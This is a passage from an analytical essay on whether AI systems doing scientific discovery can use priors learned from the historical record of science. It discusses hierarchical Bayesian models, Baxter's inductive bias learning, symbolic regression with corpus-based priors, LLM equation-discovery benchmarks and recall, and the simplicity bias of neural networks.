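The levels also answer Popper's objection that a line cannot be more probable than a parabola. Suppose the linear model has probability 0.6 and the quadratic model 0.4, and that the quadratic model gives a tenth of its probability to curves whose x² coefficient is zero. The true curve is then a straight line with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If straight lines count as parabolas, the curve is a parabola with probability 1, so a line is no more probable than a parabola, as logic requires. But the linear model can be more probable than the quadratic one because the two models are rival accounts of how the curve arose, not nested sets of curves.

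### A penalty that needs no record

The straight line led early because of the averaging. A flexible model generates many curves, and most of them fit any particular data badly, which lowers the model's average. Henderson and colleagues point out that this happens even if the curves' priors are not exactly even, as long as they are not concentrated on the curves that happen to fit best. A model too rigid to fit the data also does badly, so a model of intermediate flexibility may do best.

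*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* describes the effect in its simplest form. Suppose two theories start with equal probability, and one contains 10 specific hypotheses while the other contains 1,000. If each theory divides its half evenly, each hypothesis in the first starts at 5 per cent and each in the second at 0.05 per cent, a ratio of 100 to one. If the data rule out all but one hypothesis in each theory, the first theory also becomes 100 times as probable as the second. If one hypothesis survives in the first theory and 50 in the second, the first is only twice as probable.

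The clock-arithmetic example works the same way. Suppose the 361 lines as a group start out as probable as the 130,321 cubics as a group. The three observations leave one line, f₁, and 19 cubics (one of which is f₁ with zeros for its extra coefficients). That is 1/361 of the lines and 1/6,859 of the cubics, so the lines as a group are now 19 times as probable as the cubics, and the learner is about 95 per cent confident that 0 goes to 0.

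The result from Henderson and colleagues doesn't depend on the history of science. They gave their model even priors and one set of points at a time, so it would have favored straight lines just as strongly if no scientist had ever found one. The result therefore doesn't support Bonk's claim that simplicity is a summary of past success. If anything, it offers a competing explanation for part of the preference for simplicity.

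The penalty depends on what counts as one theory. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* concedes that it is unclear whether Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy are two theories or two versions of one theory about circles. The rigged family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ raises the same problem. Exactly one of its 361 members fits the three observations, so if the family counts as one theory, it does just as well as the lines.

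### What only earlier problems can teach

A learner can use a record of earlier problems to separate the lines from the rigged family. Suppose it has K theories and starts by treating every possible set of shares of problems they govern as equally likely. If a theory governed s of the N earlier problems, the chance that it governs the next one is (s + 1)/(N + K). If lines governed 40 earlier problems and the rigged family governed none, lines start the next problem 41 times as probable as the rigged family. This is close to Bonk's frequency of success, except that a listed theory with no successes keeps a small probability without anyone adding a placeholder.

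The record and the automatic penalty can favour different hypotheses. In a field where general cubics governed eight of ten earlier problems and lines governed two, the prior for another cubic is 9/12, or 75 per cent. After three observations like those in the example, the penalty favours a line by 19 to 1 and the record favours a cubic by 3 to 1. Together they give odds of 19 to 3 for a line, a probability of 86 per cent. If cubics had governed 98 of 100 earlier problems, the learner would favour a cubic after the same observations.

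Henderson and colleagues describe an experiment by Mansinghka and colleagues in which a program had to work out which of 16 variables caused which. Some of the variables were diseases and the rest symptoms, and only diseases caused symptoms. After 20 examples, a hierarchical learner had put most of its probability on this pattern, although it still couldn't identify any specific link. After a few more examples, it used the pattern to find the links with near-perfect accuracy. A learner with an even prior over all possible networks gave substantial probability to links that didn't exist, including some from symptoms to diseases. The hierarchical learner did better here because it had learned the pattern. It could do so before it could identify any specific link because the pattern held across the whole network, and each link gave a little evidence for it.

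### Baxter's theory of learning a bias

The counterpart in machine learning is Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011, first published in 2000), which treats a learner's bias as the set of hypotheses from which it may choose. A large set requires a lot of data, but a small one may not contain a good answer. Baxter's learner starts with a family of such sets, receives m examples of each of n tasks, and looks for the set whose best hypotheses fit the tasks most closely on average. The tasks are independent random draws from an "environment", a fixed probability distribution over tasks.

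The main theorem concerns the error of the best hypothesis in the chosen set, averaged over new tasks from the same environment. With probability at least 1 − δ, this exceeds the average error on the training examples by at most ε, provided there are enough examples of each task and

n ≥ (256/ε²) × ln(8C/δ)

where C measures how many appreciably different sets the family contains.

Baxter then applies the theorem to a neural network that computes k features of its input, using W adjustable weights that all the tasks share. When n tasks are learned together, the network needs on the order of k + W/n examples per task. If we ignore the constants, a network with 10 features and 10,000 weights needs 10,010 examples to learn one task alone, 110 per task to learn 100 tasks together, and 11 per task to learn 10,000 together. A learner that already knew the right features would need 10. Baxter also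 proves a lower bound of the same form for a version with yes-or-no features, so the saving there is not just the result of a loose upper bound.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's bound on the number of tasks is about 130,000 even when C is 1, its lowest possible value. Few if any sciences have that many known laws. But that many tasks is sufficient rather than necessary, and Baxter suspects that the bound is far too high. In one experiment, features learned from only 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify some 2,600 others, although the network had several hundred thousand weights. The theorem shows that a model can learn a bias from a long enough record, but it is not much use for estimating how long the record must be.

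The guarantee also applies only to the average error on new tasks. If that average is 0.05, as many as one task in ten could have an error of 0.5 or more. A bias learned from ordinary scientific problems could therefore meet the guarantee and still fail on every revolutionary problem, as long as revolutionary problems are rare.

### Whether the next problem comes from the same source

Baxter's guarantee holds only for new tasks from the environment that produced the old ones. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) still makes this standard assumption. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes it for programs that learn by trial and reward. Its bound includes measures of how much the starting conditions, dynamics and rewards differ between old and new tasks. The bound helps if someone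 can estimate these differences, which is difficult for problems nobody has met yet.

Statisticians call quantities exchangeable if, before seeing the data, they have no reason to treat one differently from another. *A Systematic Review of Systematic Reviews and Panoramic Meta-Analysis* gives HIV rates in Britain and South Africa as an example of quantities that are not exchangeable. Combining a small British survey with a large South African one would make the British estimate more precise, but it would be a mistake because the rate in one country is a poor guide to the rate in the other.

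Medicine has a large enough record of trials to show when a learned prior helps and when it hurts. In *Meta-analysis with a single study*, van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025) fitted a hierarchical model to 18,368 clinical trials from 1,635 meta-analyses, each of which combines trials of one treatment. They used the result as a prior for interpreting single trials. Suppose a trial finds an effect of 0.7 on a standardized scale, with a standard error of 0.7. Their prior, centred on zero, reduces the estimate of the treatment's average effect across similar trials to 0.17. In a simulated copy of the database, taking each trial at face value gave such estimates a mean squared error of 0.28, and using the prior cut it to 0.12. But when the true effect was large, as in a rare breakthrough, taking the trial at face value worked better.

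In science, the assumption that new problems resemble earlier ones is most doubtful for the problems people have failed to solve, which are also the ones they would most like AI to help with. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 laws in some field have familiar forms and 100 have unfamiliar ones, and that scientists have found 95 per cent of the familiar laws and 20 per cent of the others. The record then contains 855 familiar laws and 20 unfamiliar ones, so a prior matched to it gives a familiar form a probability of about 98 per cent. But only 45 of the 125 laws still to be found, or 36 per cent, have familiar forms, because scientists were more likely to find the familiar laws. A hierarchical model could allow for this by including a hypothesis about which laws scientists tend to find, but learning that would require a record of failures.

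A model can also learn which problems belong together. Kemp and colleagues extended theirs to sort categories into kinds, each with its own version of A, without specifying the number of kinds in advance. They gave it two examples from each of four categories. In two of the categories the members were solid objects that shared a shape, and in the other two they were non-solid substances that shared a material. The model separated objects from substances, and when given a single solid example from a new category, it predicted that the rest would have the same shape. The same method could group sciences that should share a prior, and assign a new field to a group based on a few visible features. This would replace the assumption that all problems come from one source with the weaker assumption that each new problem resembles some earlier group.

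### What the top level takes for granted

Every level except the top gets its prior from the level above. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that someone must supply the top level's prior and the rules by which each level generates the next. They hope to make the top prior simple enough to be unobjectionable. Its exact probabilities often matter little. In the two-value marble example, a learner that began at 100 to 1 against A = 0.1 would favour it after nine matching pairs.

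The influence of other assumptions doesn't fade as data accumulates. The marble learner must be built with a definition of a bag and the assumption that bags may be uniform in colour. It also assumes that the order of the bags is irrelevant. A rival overhypothesis is that bags opened before 2030 are uniform and later ones are mixed. Every bag opened so far supports this exactly as well as it supports plain uniformity, but the model excludes it because no value of A can express it. A programmer could let A depend on the date, but would then have to choose a prior over how A might change, which raises the grue puzzle again at the level of overhypotheses.

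A hierarchical learner can still reach hypotheses that nobody has written down. Suppose it has learned that behaviours cause diseases and that diseases cause symptoms, and the data then link factory work to chest pain in a way that no known disease explains. Henderson and colleagues show that the learner can introduce a new disease between the two, because its rules for building networks already allow for extra diseases. They use the philosopher John Earman's distinction between weak revolutions, in which the new theory was already among the possibilities, and strong ones, in which it was not. Hierarchical models account only for weak revolutions. Henderson and colleagues doubt that purely strong revolutions are common, since in most supposed cases older frameworks did much to guide the development of the new theory.

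If they are right, an AI could inherit a prior from past science and still arrive at most new theories, provided its rules for building hypotheses are rich enough. Those rules amount to a language, and updating on the scientific record can only shift probability among hypotheses the language can express. The choice of language, which was a problem for Solomonoff's prior, is therefore also a problem at the top of the hierarchy.

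## Equation-finding programs whose priors are learned from known laws

Symbolic regression is a computer search for the formula that best describes a set of measurements. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts only the numbers in it. A symbolic regression program also searches over forms, combining operations such as addition, multiplication and sine from a list that its user supplies. This list limits which formulas the program can consider.

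Most equation-finding programs store a formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the tips and an operation at every other point. In genetic programming, a common method, the computer starts with a population of trees, alters them at random, swaps branches between them and keeps the ones that fit the data best. The number of possible trees grows so quickly with size that a long search nearly always finds some strange formula that fits the noise. Many programs penalize long formulas to make this less likely. A few research groups have instead used priors learned from equations that scientists already accept, which are the most literal use so far of science's track record as a prior.

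### A prior from Wikipedia

Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian machine scientist*, collected 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia pages about scientific equations named after people. They counted the operations in each one. Newton's law of gravitation, Gm₁m₂/r², has two multiplications, one division and one square. They then looked for a prior that would generate formulas with the same average count of each operation as the corpus, and the same average squared count. Many priors do this, so they took the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread out. It has the form

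p(f) ∝ exp(−Σ(aₒnₒ + bₒnₒ²))

where nₒ is the number of times operation o appears in formula f, and the numbers aₒ and bₒ come from fitting the corpus.

The program gives each formula a description length, and the shortest is the most plausible:

L(f) = B(f)/2 − log p(f)

B is the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each adjustable parameter. If every formula had the same prior, the ranking would depend on B alone. But B penalizes only parameters, not structure, so a complicated formula with few parameters could score best by fitting the noise. The second term is meant to prevent this.

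The prior's influence fades as data accumulate. Suppose two formulas have equally many parameters, the prior makes the first 1,000 times as probable as the second, and each measurement favours the second by 0.05 on the natural-log scale. The first starts 6.9 ahead on that scale. It still leads by 5.9 after 20 measurements, and the second overtakes it after about 140. Guimerà and colleagues find this reassuring because a poor prior does no lasting harm when data are plentiful.

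In their main test, the program recovered the formula x₁(θ₁ + x₂)cos(x₁)/(θ₂ log θ₂) from 400 noisy points, and could do it with as few as 100. Three rival programs, Eureqa, EFS and EPLEX, failed with 400 points and returned formulas that were too complicated. The target formula was not in the Wikipedia corpus, but the researchers had drawn it at random from the program's prior, so it was the kind of formula that the prior favors. The rivals also used different search methods and scores, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the corpus.

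Another test used real data, and its design favoured the prior less. In the early 1930s Johann Nikuradse measured how the friction of turbulent flow in pipes depends on their roughness and on the Reynolds number, which rises with the speed of the flow. Guimerà and colleagues sampled more than 18,000 formulas for these data. Many fitted very well, but none was much more plausible than the rest, so they used the median of the whole sample to make predictions. It predicted unseen data more accurately than the three rivals did. Far above the measured range, the median also gave a constant friction, as theory requires, although many of the individual formulas did not. This is good evidence for keeping a spread of hypotheses instead of a single winner, but little evidence on whether the spread should come from Wikipedia. Guimerà and colleagues call the use of a corpus "somewhat arbitrary" and expect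 that users will need to adapt it to their problem.

The corpus is also only a rough stand-in for the record Bonk had in mind. It shows how often an operation appears in famous equations, but not how many problems each equation has solved or which proposals failed.

### Why a sum of sines beats a nested sine

The Wikipedia prior counts a formula's operations but ignores how they are arranged. It makes sin x + sin y and sin(sin(x + y)) equally probable because each contains two sines, one addition and two variables. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, point out that a physicist would expect the sum of sines. They replaced the counts with a small language model of operators, which works through a formula's tree from the top and gives each symbol a probability that depends on the symbol above it. Where an operation joins two branches, the right-hand symbol's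 probability also depends on the left-hand one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the prior for the whole formula.

The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Step | sin x + sin y | Probability | sin(sin(x + y)) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Addition at the top | 0.2 | Sine at the top | 0.05 |
| 2 | Sine on the left of an addition | 0.05 | Sine directly inside a sine | 0.001 |
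| 3 | Sine on the right, beside another sine | 0.3 | Addition inside a sine | 0.2 |
| 4 | Variable inside the first sine | 0.5 | Variable on the left of an addition | 0.4 |
| 5 | Variable inside the second sine | 0.5 | Variable on the right, beside another variable | 0.4 |
| Product | | 0.00075 | | 0.0000016 |

The sum of sines is about 470 times as probable. Most of the difference comes from the second step, because scientists hardly ever put one sine directly inside another.

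The real model learned its probabilities from 161 equations: 100 from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, 20 from other textbooks and 41 from Wikipedia. Many reasonable pairs of symbols never occur in so small a set, so the model reserves some probability for unseen pairs and divides it according to how common each symbol is on its own. This is a more principled version of the placeholder that Bonk used for forms with no record. A known flaw is that an unseen pair of common symbols gets a high probability even if nobody would ever write it.

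### Record-based prior against general simplicity measure

Bartlett and colleagues directly compared their operator model, a record-based prior, with a plain description-length rule, a general simplicity measure that penalizes the number of symbols in a formula and the number of different kinds, regardless of what scientists have written. They added heavy noise to five standard test functions and evaluated every formula of up to eight symbols, so the results did not depend on luck in the search.

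| True function | Rule that found it more reliably |
|---|---|
| √x | Plain description length |
| 1.57 + 2.43x | Plain description length |
| 1.3 + 0.13√x | Plain description length |
| −2.13 + 0.13 sin x | About equal |
| 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)) | Operator model |

The operator model helped recover the last function, Korns-7, from fewer data points. Korns-7 rises steeply and then levels off, like many quantities in science, and has the same shape as the first of Bonk's two salmon-growth curves. The model did worst on the square root, which the plain rule found every time. The model often ranked the correct answer third, behind x raised to an adjustable power, probably because powers are more common than square roots in the 161 equations.

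The plain rule usually did best. But nobody chose these functions for their resemblance to laws of nature, so the comparison did not test the operator model on the kind of function it was designed for.

Bartlett and colleagues then used 1,590 supernovae to study how the expansion rate of the universe has changed. Their variable x is 1 plus the redshift, the fraction by which expansion has stretched the light, so a larger x means an earlier time. In the standard model of cosmology, the square of the expansion rate is θ₀ + θ₁x³. The formula ranked first under the plain rule was θ₀xˣ, which is short and uses few kinds of symbol but looks like almost nothing in physics. When the researchers replaced the plain rule's penalty on symbols with the operator model, the xˣ formulas dropped out of the top four. Sums of whole-number powers of x took their place, and the standard model's equation, which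 was not among the 161, rose to fourth.

This is encouraging, but in fourth place the equation was still about 5.6 times less probable than the top formula, (2x² + 1)/θ₀. All the leading formulas fitted the supernovae reasonably well, so the prior largely determined their order. The main reason to call the new order better is that it is closer to what cosmologists already believed because of general relativity. When the researchers also changed how they treated the adjustable constants, the top formula became θ₀ raised to the power 1/(θ₁ + 2x). They also found this formula unappealing, and suggested that the prior hadn't penalized it because the model covered too few symbols at a time.

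The operator model also gave dividing by a constant a higher probability than multiplying by a constant. It made x(2x + 1/x)/θ₀ about 1.5 times as probable as x(2x + 1/x) × θ₀, although the two expressions describe the same set of curves because θ₀ is adjustable. Bartlett and colleagues note that a different corpus could reverse the preference. The model's prior therefore reflects the notation used in its corpus as well as any regularities in nature.

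### How often physics uses each operation

A prior drawn from one collection of equations would be hard to trust if other collections gave very different frequencies. The same three researchers and Andrei Constantin compared four collections in *Statistical patterns in the equations of physics* (2026). They counted every symbol, including variables and constants, and ranked the symbols in each collection from most to least common.

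| Collection | Formulas | Symbols counted | Kinds of symbol | Decay rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman's lectures | 100 | 1,173 | 19 | 0.34 |
| Wikipedia's named equations (physics) | 78 | 839 | 19 | 0.35 |
| A review of theories of cosmic inflation | 71 | 1,371 | 23 | 0.27 |
| *The Cambridge Handbook of Physics Formulas* | 852 | 9,449 | 40 | 0.33 |

In every collection, symbol frequency falls roughly exponentially with rank. In three of them it is proportional to e^(−r/3), where r is the rank, so each symbol is about 28 per cent rarer than the one before. In Feynman's lectures, variables rank first with 30 per cent of all symbols and the hyperbolic tangent nineteenth with 0.085 per cent, a ratio of about 350 to 1. The exponential law predicts about 400 to 1, while Zipf's law, which words in ordinary language follow, would predict about 19 to 1.

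Constantin and colleagues also generated 100 collections of random formulas with the same sizes and lengths as the Feynman collection. Symbols of the same type, such as operations that join two quantities, were about equally common in the random formulas, whereas the real formulas mainly use multiplication and division. Operations on a single quantity, such as sines and square roots, should make up about a third of the symbols in long random formulas, but they make up less than a seventh in three of the real collections and at most a fifth in the fourth.

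Part of this pattern follows from units. A mass can be multiplied by a speed but not added to it, and the sine of three kilograms is undefined. A program that enforced consistent units could therefore reproduce some of the pattern without learning from a corpus. Constantin and colleagues suspect that a deeper "meta-law" explains some of the rest, though human writing habits may also contribute.

They propose using the pattern as a prior. The exponential curve alone isn't enough, because it would fit equally well if hyperbolic tangents and multiplications swapped frequencies, so they also include which symbols are common. The prior still doesn't account for the symbols' order, so it can't distinguish the sum of sines from the nested sine. The study left out every law that contains a derivative or an integral, including the usual forms of Maxwell's equations and Schrödinger's equation, so a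 prior based on it would give no guidance on much of fundamental physics.

The 71 formulas in the inflation collection, unlike those in the other collections, are all proposals for the same quantity, the energy density of a field that may have driven the early universe's expansion. Nearly all of them must therefore be wrong. A prior fitted to them would capture what cosmologists like to propose but not which proposals succeed. The collection's frequencies also fall more slowly, roughly as e^(−r/4). Constantin and colleagues attribute this partly to simplified units and partly to the freedom that speculative theories allow.

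### Separate priors for separate fields

*Parsing the Language of Expression* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) learned separate priors for physics, biology, chemistry and engineering from 10,000 papers in each field. It found that physicists often add an exponential to a sine or cosine, which suits oscillations, while chemists often add an exponential to a logarithm and put a ratio inside an exponential, as in the standard formula for how reaction rates depend on temperature. The program penalizes departures from its field's habits heavily at first and relaxes the penalty as training goes on.

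Huang and colleagues ran each of three search methods with and without the prior, so their comparison isolates its effect better than the Wikipedia study did. The versions with the prior recovered more equations at every level of noise, for both Feynman's physics equations and 200 equations from biology. The physics test somewhat favored the prior, since Feynman's equations belong to the same tradition as the papers it was learned from. The prior made little difference in a separate test on an artificial fluid-dynamics formula with nested sines, roots and logarithms. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to the prior and that bias remains a problem despite careful data collection.

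The program also forbids certain combinations, including an exponential directly inside another exponential. Taken literally, this rule excludes the second of Bonk's salmon curves, L·exp(−e^(−k(t − t₀))), which biologists use. The program could then never find this curve, however much data it had. Huang and colleagues treat merely rare combinations more sensibly, by giving them a small probability.

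The choice of texts and the way of counting can also change the result a lot. In the papers, addition was the most common operation in all four fields, and division was the rarest. In the four physics collections, division is about three to five times as common as addition. The two studies build their expression trees differently, which may partly explain the conflict. But research papers also contain intermediate steps and models that later failed, so a prior learned from them reflects what scientists write more than what has succeeded.

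### Facts about the subject instead of shapes

The previous priors all concern the shape of an equation, whereas Norton's examples suggested that scientists rely more on facts about their subject. Some programs can use such facts directly. *Probabilistic Regular Tree Priors for Scientific Symbolic Reasoning* (Schneider, Totounferoush and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets an expert write rules about a formula's structure, for instance that a force should depend on the distance between two particles and not on where the pair is. The method can automatically combine this rule with a second one, such as that units must be consistent.

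In *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the description of a problem and suggests constraints, such as that bacteria grow poorly at extreme temperatures. Human experts check the suggestions against general knowledge and the data, and the language model then turns the approved ones into short programs that test each candidate equation. The penalty for breaking a constraint starts small and grows as the search proceeds.

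On data about bacterial growth, the gradual penalty greatly improved predictions outside the range of the training data. The full program's error there was 0.0016, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. When Xiao and colleagues instead discarded every offending equation from the start, the error rose to 0.298, although the fit within the training range was slightly better. Their explanation is that early equations that break a rule can still lead to good ones. They also tried false constraints, placing the best conditions for growth at 15°C and pH 4 instead of 37°C and pH 7. The program then did about as well as with no constraints at all. Both results come from a single dataset, and Xiao and colleagues report the best of several runs.

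### Language models as the prior

A large language model trained on scientific text has learned both the common shapes of equations and facts about particular subjects, so researchers have begun to use one in place of an explicit prior. King describes a system called LLM-SR, which uses a language model to write candidate equations as short computer programs. Numerical software then fits their constants, and an evolutionary search improves the best ones. Researchers don't have to choose a corpus or write down rules, but they can't inspect the prior, and a candidate may come from general knowledge about the field or from memory of the exact equation.

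Many standard tests use Feynman's equations, which are widely printed in textbooks, so a language model may well be remembering the answers rather than finding them. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen3-32B exactly recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations and 17 of 63 equations from another well-known set, and interprets this as a sign of recall. It recommends hiding variable names, since a problem that mentions two masses and a distance almost gives the answer away.

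Recall can be seen as an extreme record-based prior that puts nearly all the probability on particular equations that have already succeeded. It works very well when the right answer is in a textbook, but it can't find a new law. The small operator model could hardly recall a whole equation, because it stores only the frequencies of short combinations.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems, to separate recall from discovery. For 111 of them, they rearranged a Feynman equation to solve for a different quantity, as one might solve the law of gravitation for distance instead of force. They dropped any that a language model could answer without seeing data. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones, such as a chemical reaction rate of kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. GPT-4o proposed the terms and checked that they were new in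 context, and two experts reviewed the results.

The best system found the right form for 31.5 per cent of the rearranged equations. Without data, the best language model found 7 per cent of these and almost none of the invented ones. Shojaee and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, so these scores are a poor guide to what today's far better models can do. The comparison between rearranged and original equations is more informative. The rearranged ones were much harder even at the same length, although the physics was identical. On the originals, the error also dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which looks more like remembering than searching. A general preference for familiar forms could explain some of the difference in difficulty, but it explains the sudden drop less well.

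Later researchers doubt that this benchmark settles the matter. *A-SR* (2026) notes that a rearranged equation can keep recognizable pieces of the original and that the problem descriptions still give hints. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025) objects that the problems are variations on a limited set of formula families. *LLM-PDESR* (2026) adds five new differential equations, a type of law the physics collections left out, though it too built them from known physical and biological processes.

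Scores on the benchmark also depend on the judge, which is a language model. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) took steps to stop the judge from altering constants in the correct equation, and every method it compared found the right form in less than 10 per cent of cases.

### A new formula made from old parts

Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, asked whether the invented problems require scientific knowledge. They took ten ordinary operations, including powers, sines, exponentials and logarithms, and mechanically expanded them into a list of 10 to 60 candidate terms, depending on the number of variables, without considering what the variables meant. A simple search then added terms one at a time. They ran the same search on terms that a language model had proposed, and on both sets together. A problem counted as solved if more than 95 per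 cent of predictions on test data were within 1 per cent of the truth.

| Source of candidate terms | Problems solved (of 129) |
|---|---|
| Fixed list | 78% |
| Language model, with variable names | 50% |
| Language model, names hidden | 41% |
| Fixed list and language model (with names) | 77% |
| Polynomials only | 28% |
| Polynomials and language model (with names) | 58% |

The fixed list beat the best published result for a system built on a language model (64 per cent), although the search budgets differed. It also solved nearly every problem that the language model's terms solved. The language model did contribute knowledge, since hiding the variable names lowered its score by nine percentage points and its suggestions doubled the score of the polynomial list. But its suggestions added almost nothing once the ten ordinary operations were available. Yao and colleagues conclude that a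 conventional search can easily find some equations that are new as a whole. Their result applies only to these problems and search budgets, and they don't claim that language models are useless for finding equations.

For most of the problems counted as solved, the formula fit the data accurately but was wrong. The fixed list led to the right form in about 20 per cent of cases, and the language model's terms did so in about 8 per cent. The test was strict, counting a form as right only if all ten of a judging model's verdicts were favourable.

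A language model's knowledge may help more with the rearranged problems than with the invented ones. In *Discovery under Hypothesis Redundancy* (2026), a language model alone recovered 71 per cent of the invented equations and only 12 per cent of the rearranged ones, while genetic programming alone recovered 96 per cent of the invented ones. The language model was thus a poor substitute for genetic programming, but adding its suggestions to the search rescued 25 of the 46 rearranged problems on which genetic programming had failed badly.

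The fixed list also draws on the record of science. Scientists already use its ten operations all the time, and the benchmark's invented terms are built from much the same operations. Yao and colleagues therefore compared a coarse record-based prior with a detailed one, and the coarse one was enough. Removing the exponentials, logarithms, sines and free powers lowered the search's performance by 50 percentage points, far more than any other change they made. For these problems, the choice of operations mattered much more than detailed knowledge of which equations had succeeded in which field. None of the problems needed an operation that scientists had not already named, so the results can't show how well either prior would work for a law that did.

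## The case for biases that do not depend on the human record

Ten ordinary operations were enough to fit most of those invented equations, so a learner may not need a detailed record of past laws. Some researchers think a general preference for simplicity is sufficient. Others want AI to learn its preferences by acting on the world, and a few doubt that simplicity is as good a guide as it is reputed to be.

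### Real data are compressible

The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible labelling of the cases, and nearly all of them look like random noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are very different, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that produces the data.

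Nobody can compute this length in general, but any compressed version of the data gives an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks as compressors. A network gives each possible label a probability, and more probable labels get shorter codes. The total length also includes the bits needed to store the network and the decompression program. Suppose a data set has 10,000 labels of two equally common kinds, which take 10,000 bits to write out. A network that is right 90 per cent of the time, and is 90 per cent confident in each answer, cuts this to about 4,700 bits. If the network and program take another 2,000, the total is 6,700. The chance that random labels would compress this much is less than 1 in 2³⁰⁰⁰. The researchers greatly compressed the labels in most of the data tables they tried and in two standard collections of labelled photographs.

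They also trained a small convolutional network on data it was not designed for. They took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks suit images in which neighbouring pixels are related, as they are in photographs but not in these tables. The network still predicted new rows well. A theoretical limit on its error, calculated from its compressed size and its fit to the training data, was close to the measured error. They conclude that a preference for simple solutions explains almost all of the network's success.

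To test language models, the researchers generated number sequences from small formulas containing addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For instance, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity, and the largest version assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

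GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of human text, so this result can't show whether its bias is general or inherited from that text. A further test avoided this problem by using untrained GPT-2 networks. The researchers set the weights at random and had each network produce a string of ten 0s and 1s. Strings that repeat a short pattern, such as 0101010101, were exponentially more common than irregular ones. Networks trained on text had a stronger preference of the same kind.

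### Turning the bias up and down

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Chris Mingard and colleagues changed the strength of the bias and observed how this affected learning. Their network takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer, so there are 128 possible combinations of inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. A function's frequency in this sample estimates its prior probability. To measure each function's complexity, they wrote out its 128 answers in order and measured how far a standard compression method could shrink the string.

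When the random weights had a narrow spread, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability, as in Solomonoff's prior. Each extra bit also roughly doubles the number of functions, so the total probability of the functions at each level of complexity was about the same.

Making the spread eight times as wide weakened the bias. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that the network nearly always computed one of them. A small weakening can have this effect. If each extra bit of complexity divides a function's probability by 1.74 instead of 2, the functions of 100 bits are together about a thousand times as probable as those of 50 bits.

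The researchers then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when the target was very complex. The pattern was similar for images of handwritten digits, where the strongly biased network's advantage shrank after the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter or half of the training images.

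The success of neural networks on so many scientific problems is good evidence that a bias can suit real data even if nobody derived it from successful theories. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the networks do well because their bias matches something deep about the structure of nature.

### Where the choice of language returns

Both groups had to choose a language before they could measure complexity. Goldblum and colleagues built their sequences from ordinary arithmetic. Mingard and colleagues used a compression method that depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, but they report similar results with other measures, so their finding does not depend on that method alone. Still, two reasonable languages can both give a constant string a shorter description than a jumbled one and differ on which of two short formulas is simpler. Researchers also kept using these kinds of network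 partly because the networks had worked on earlier problems, so the networks' biases are not completely independent of past success.

Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalize at all from how to make a reasonably good network better. They address only the first question, and think that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that arise in training. Choosing between serious scientific theories is more like the second question. Both of Bonk's salmon-growth curves are short enough that no sensible penalty on complexity would rule them out, and the same is true of θ₀xˣ, the formula that plain description length ranked first for the supernovae.

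Goldblum and colleagues would choose between models by testing them on held-out data. They calculate that if someone picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, its error on new data will almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. With only 20 examples, the same kind of formula allows a gap of more than 75 points, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee. They also point out that standard transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input. This prevents them from running many short programs that would generalize well, so their bias only roughly matches Solomonoff's.

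A general measure would look insufficient if a prior based on the human record, and fixed in advance, repeatedly identified new laws from fewer measurements than the general measure needed. The case for using the record would be much weaker if several ordinary languages, chosen without looking at past theories, did just as well on small data sets. The direct comparison by Bartlett and colleagues slightly favours the general measure, though only on standard test functions.

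### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to building human knowledge into AI at all. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build in what they know about a subject, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a general method that uses much more computation eventually overtakes theirs.

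The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods of discovery, chiefly search and learning, and leave out even simple ideas about space, objects and symmetry.

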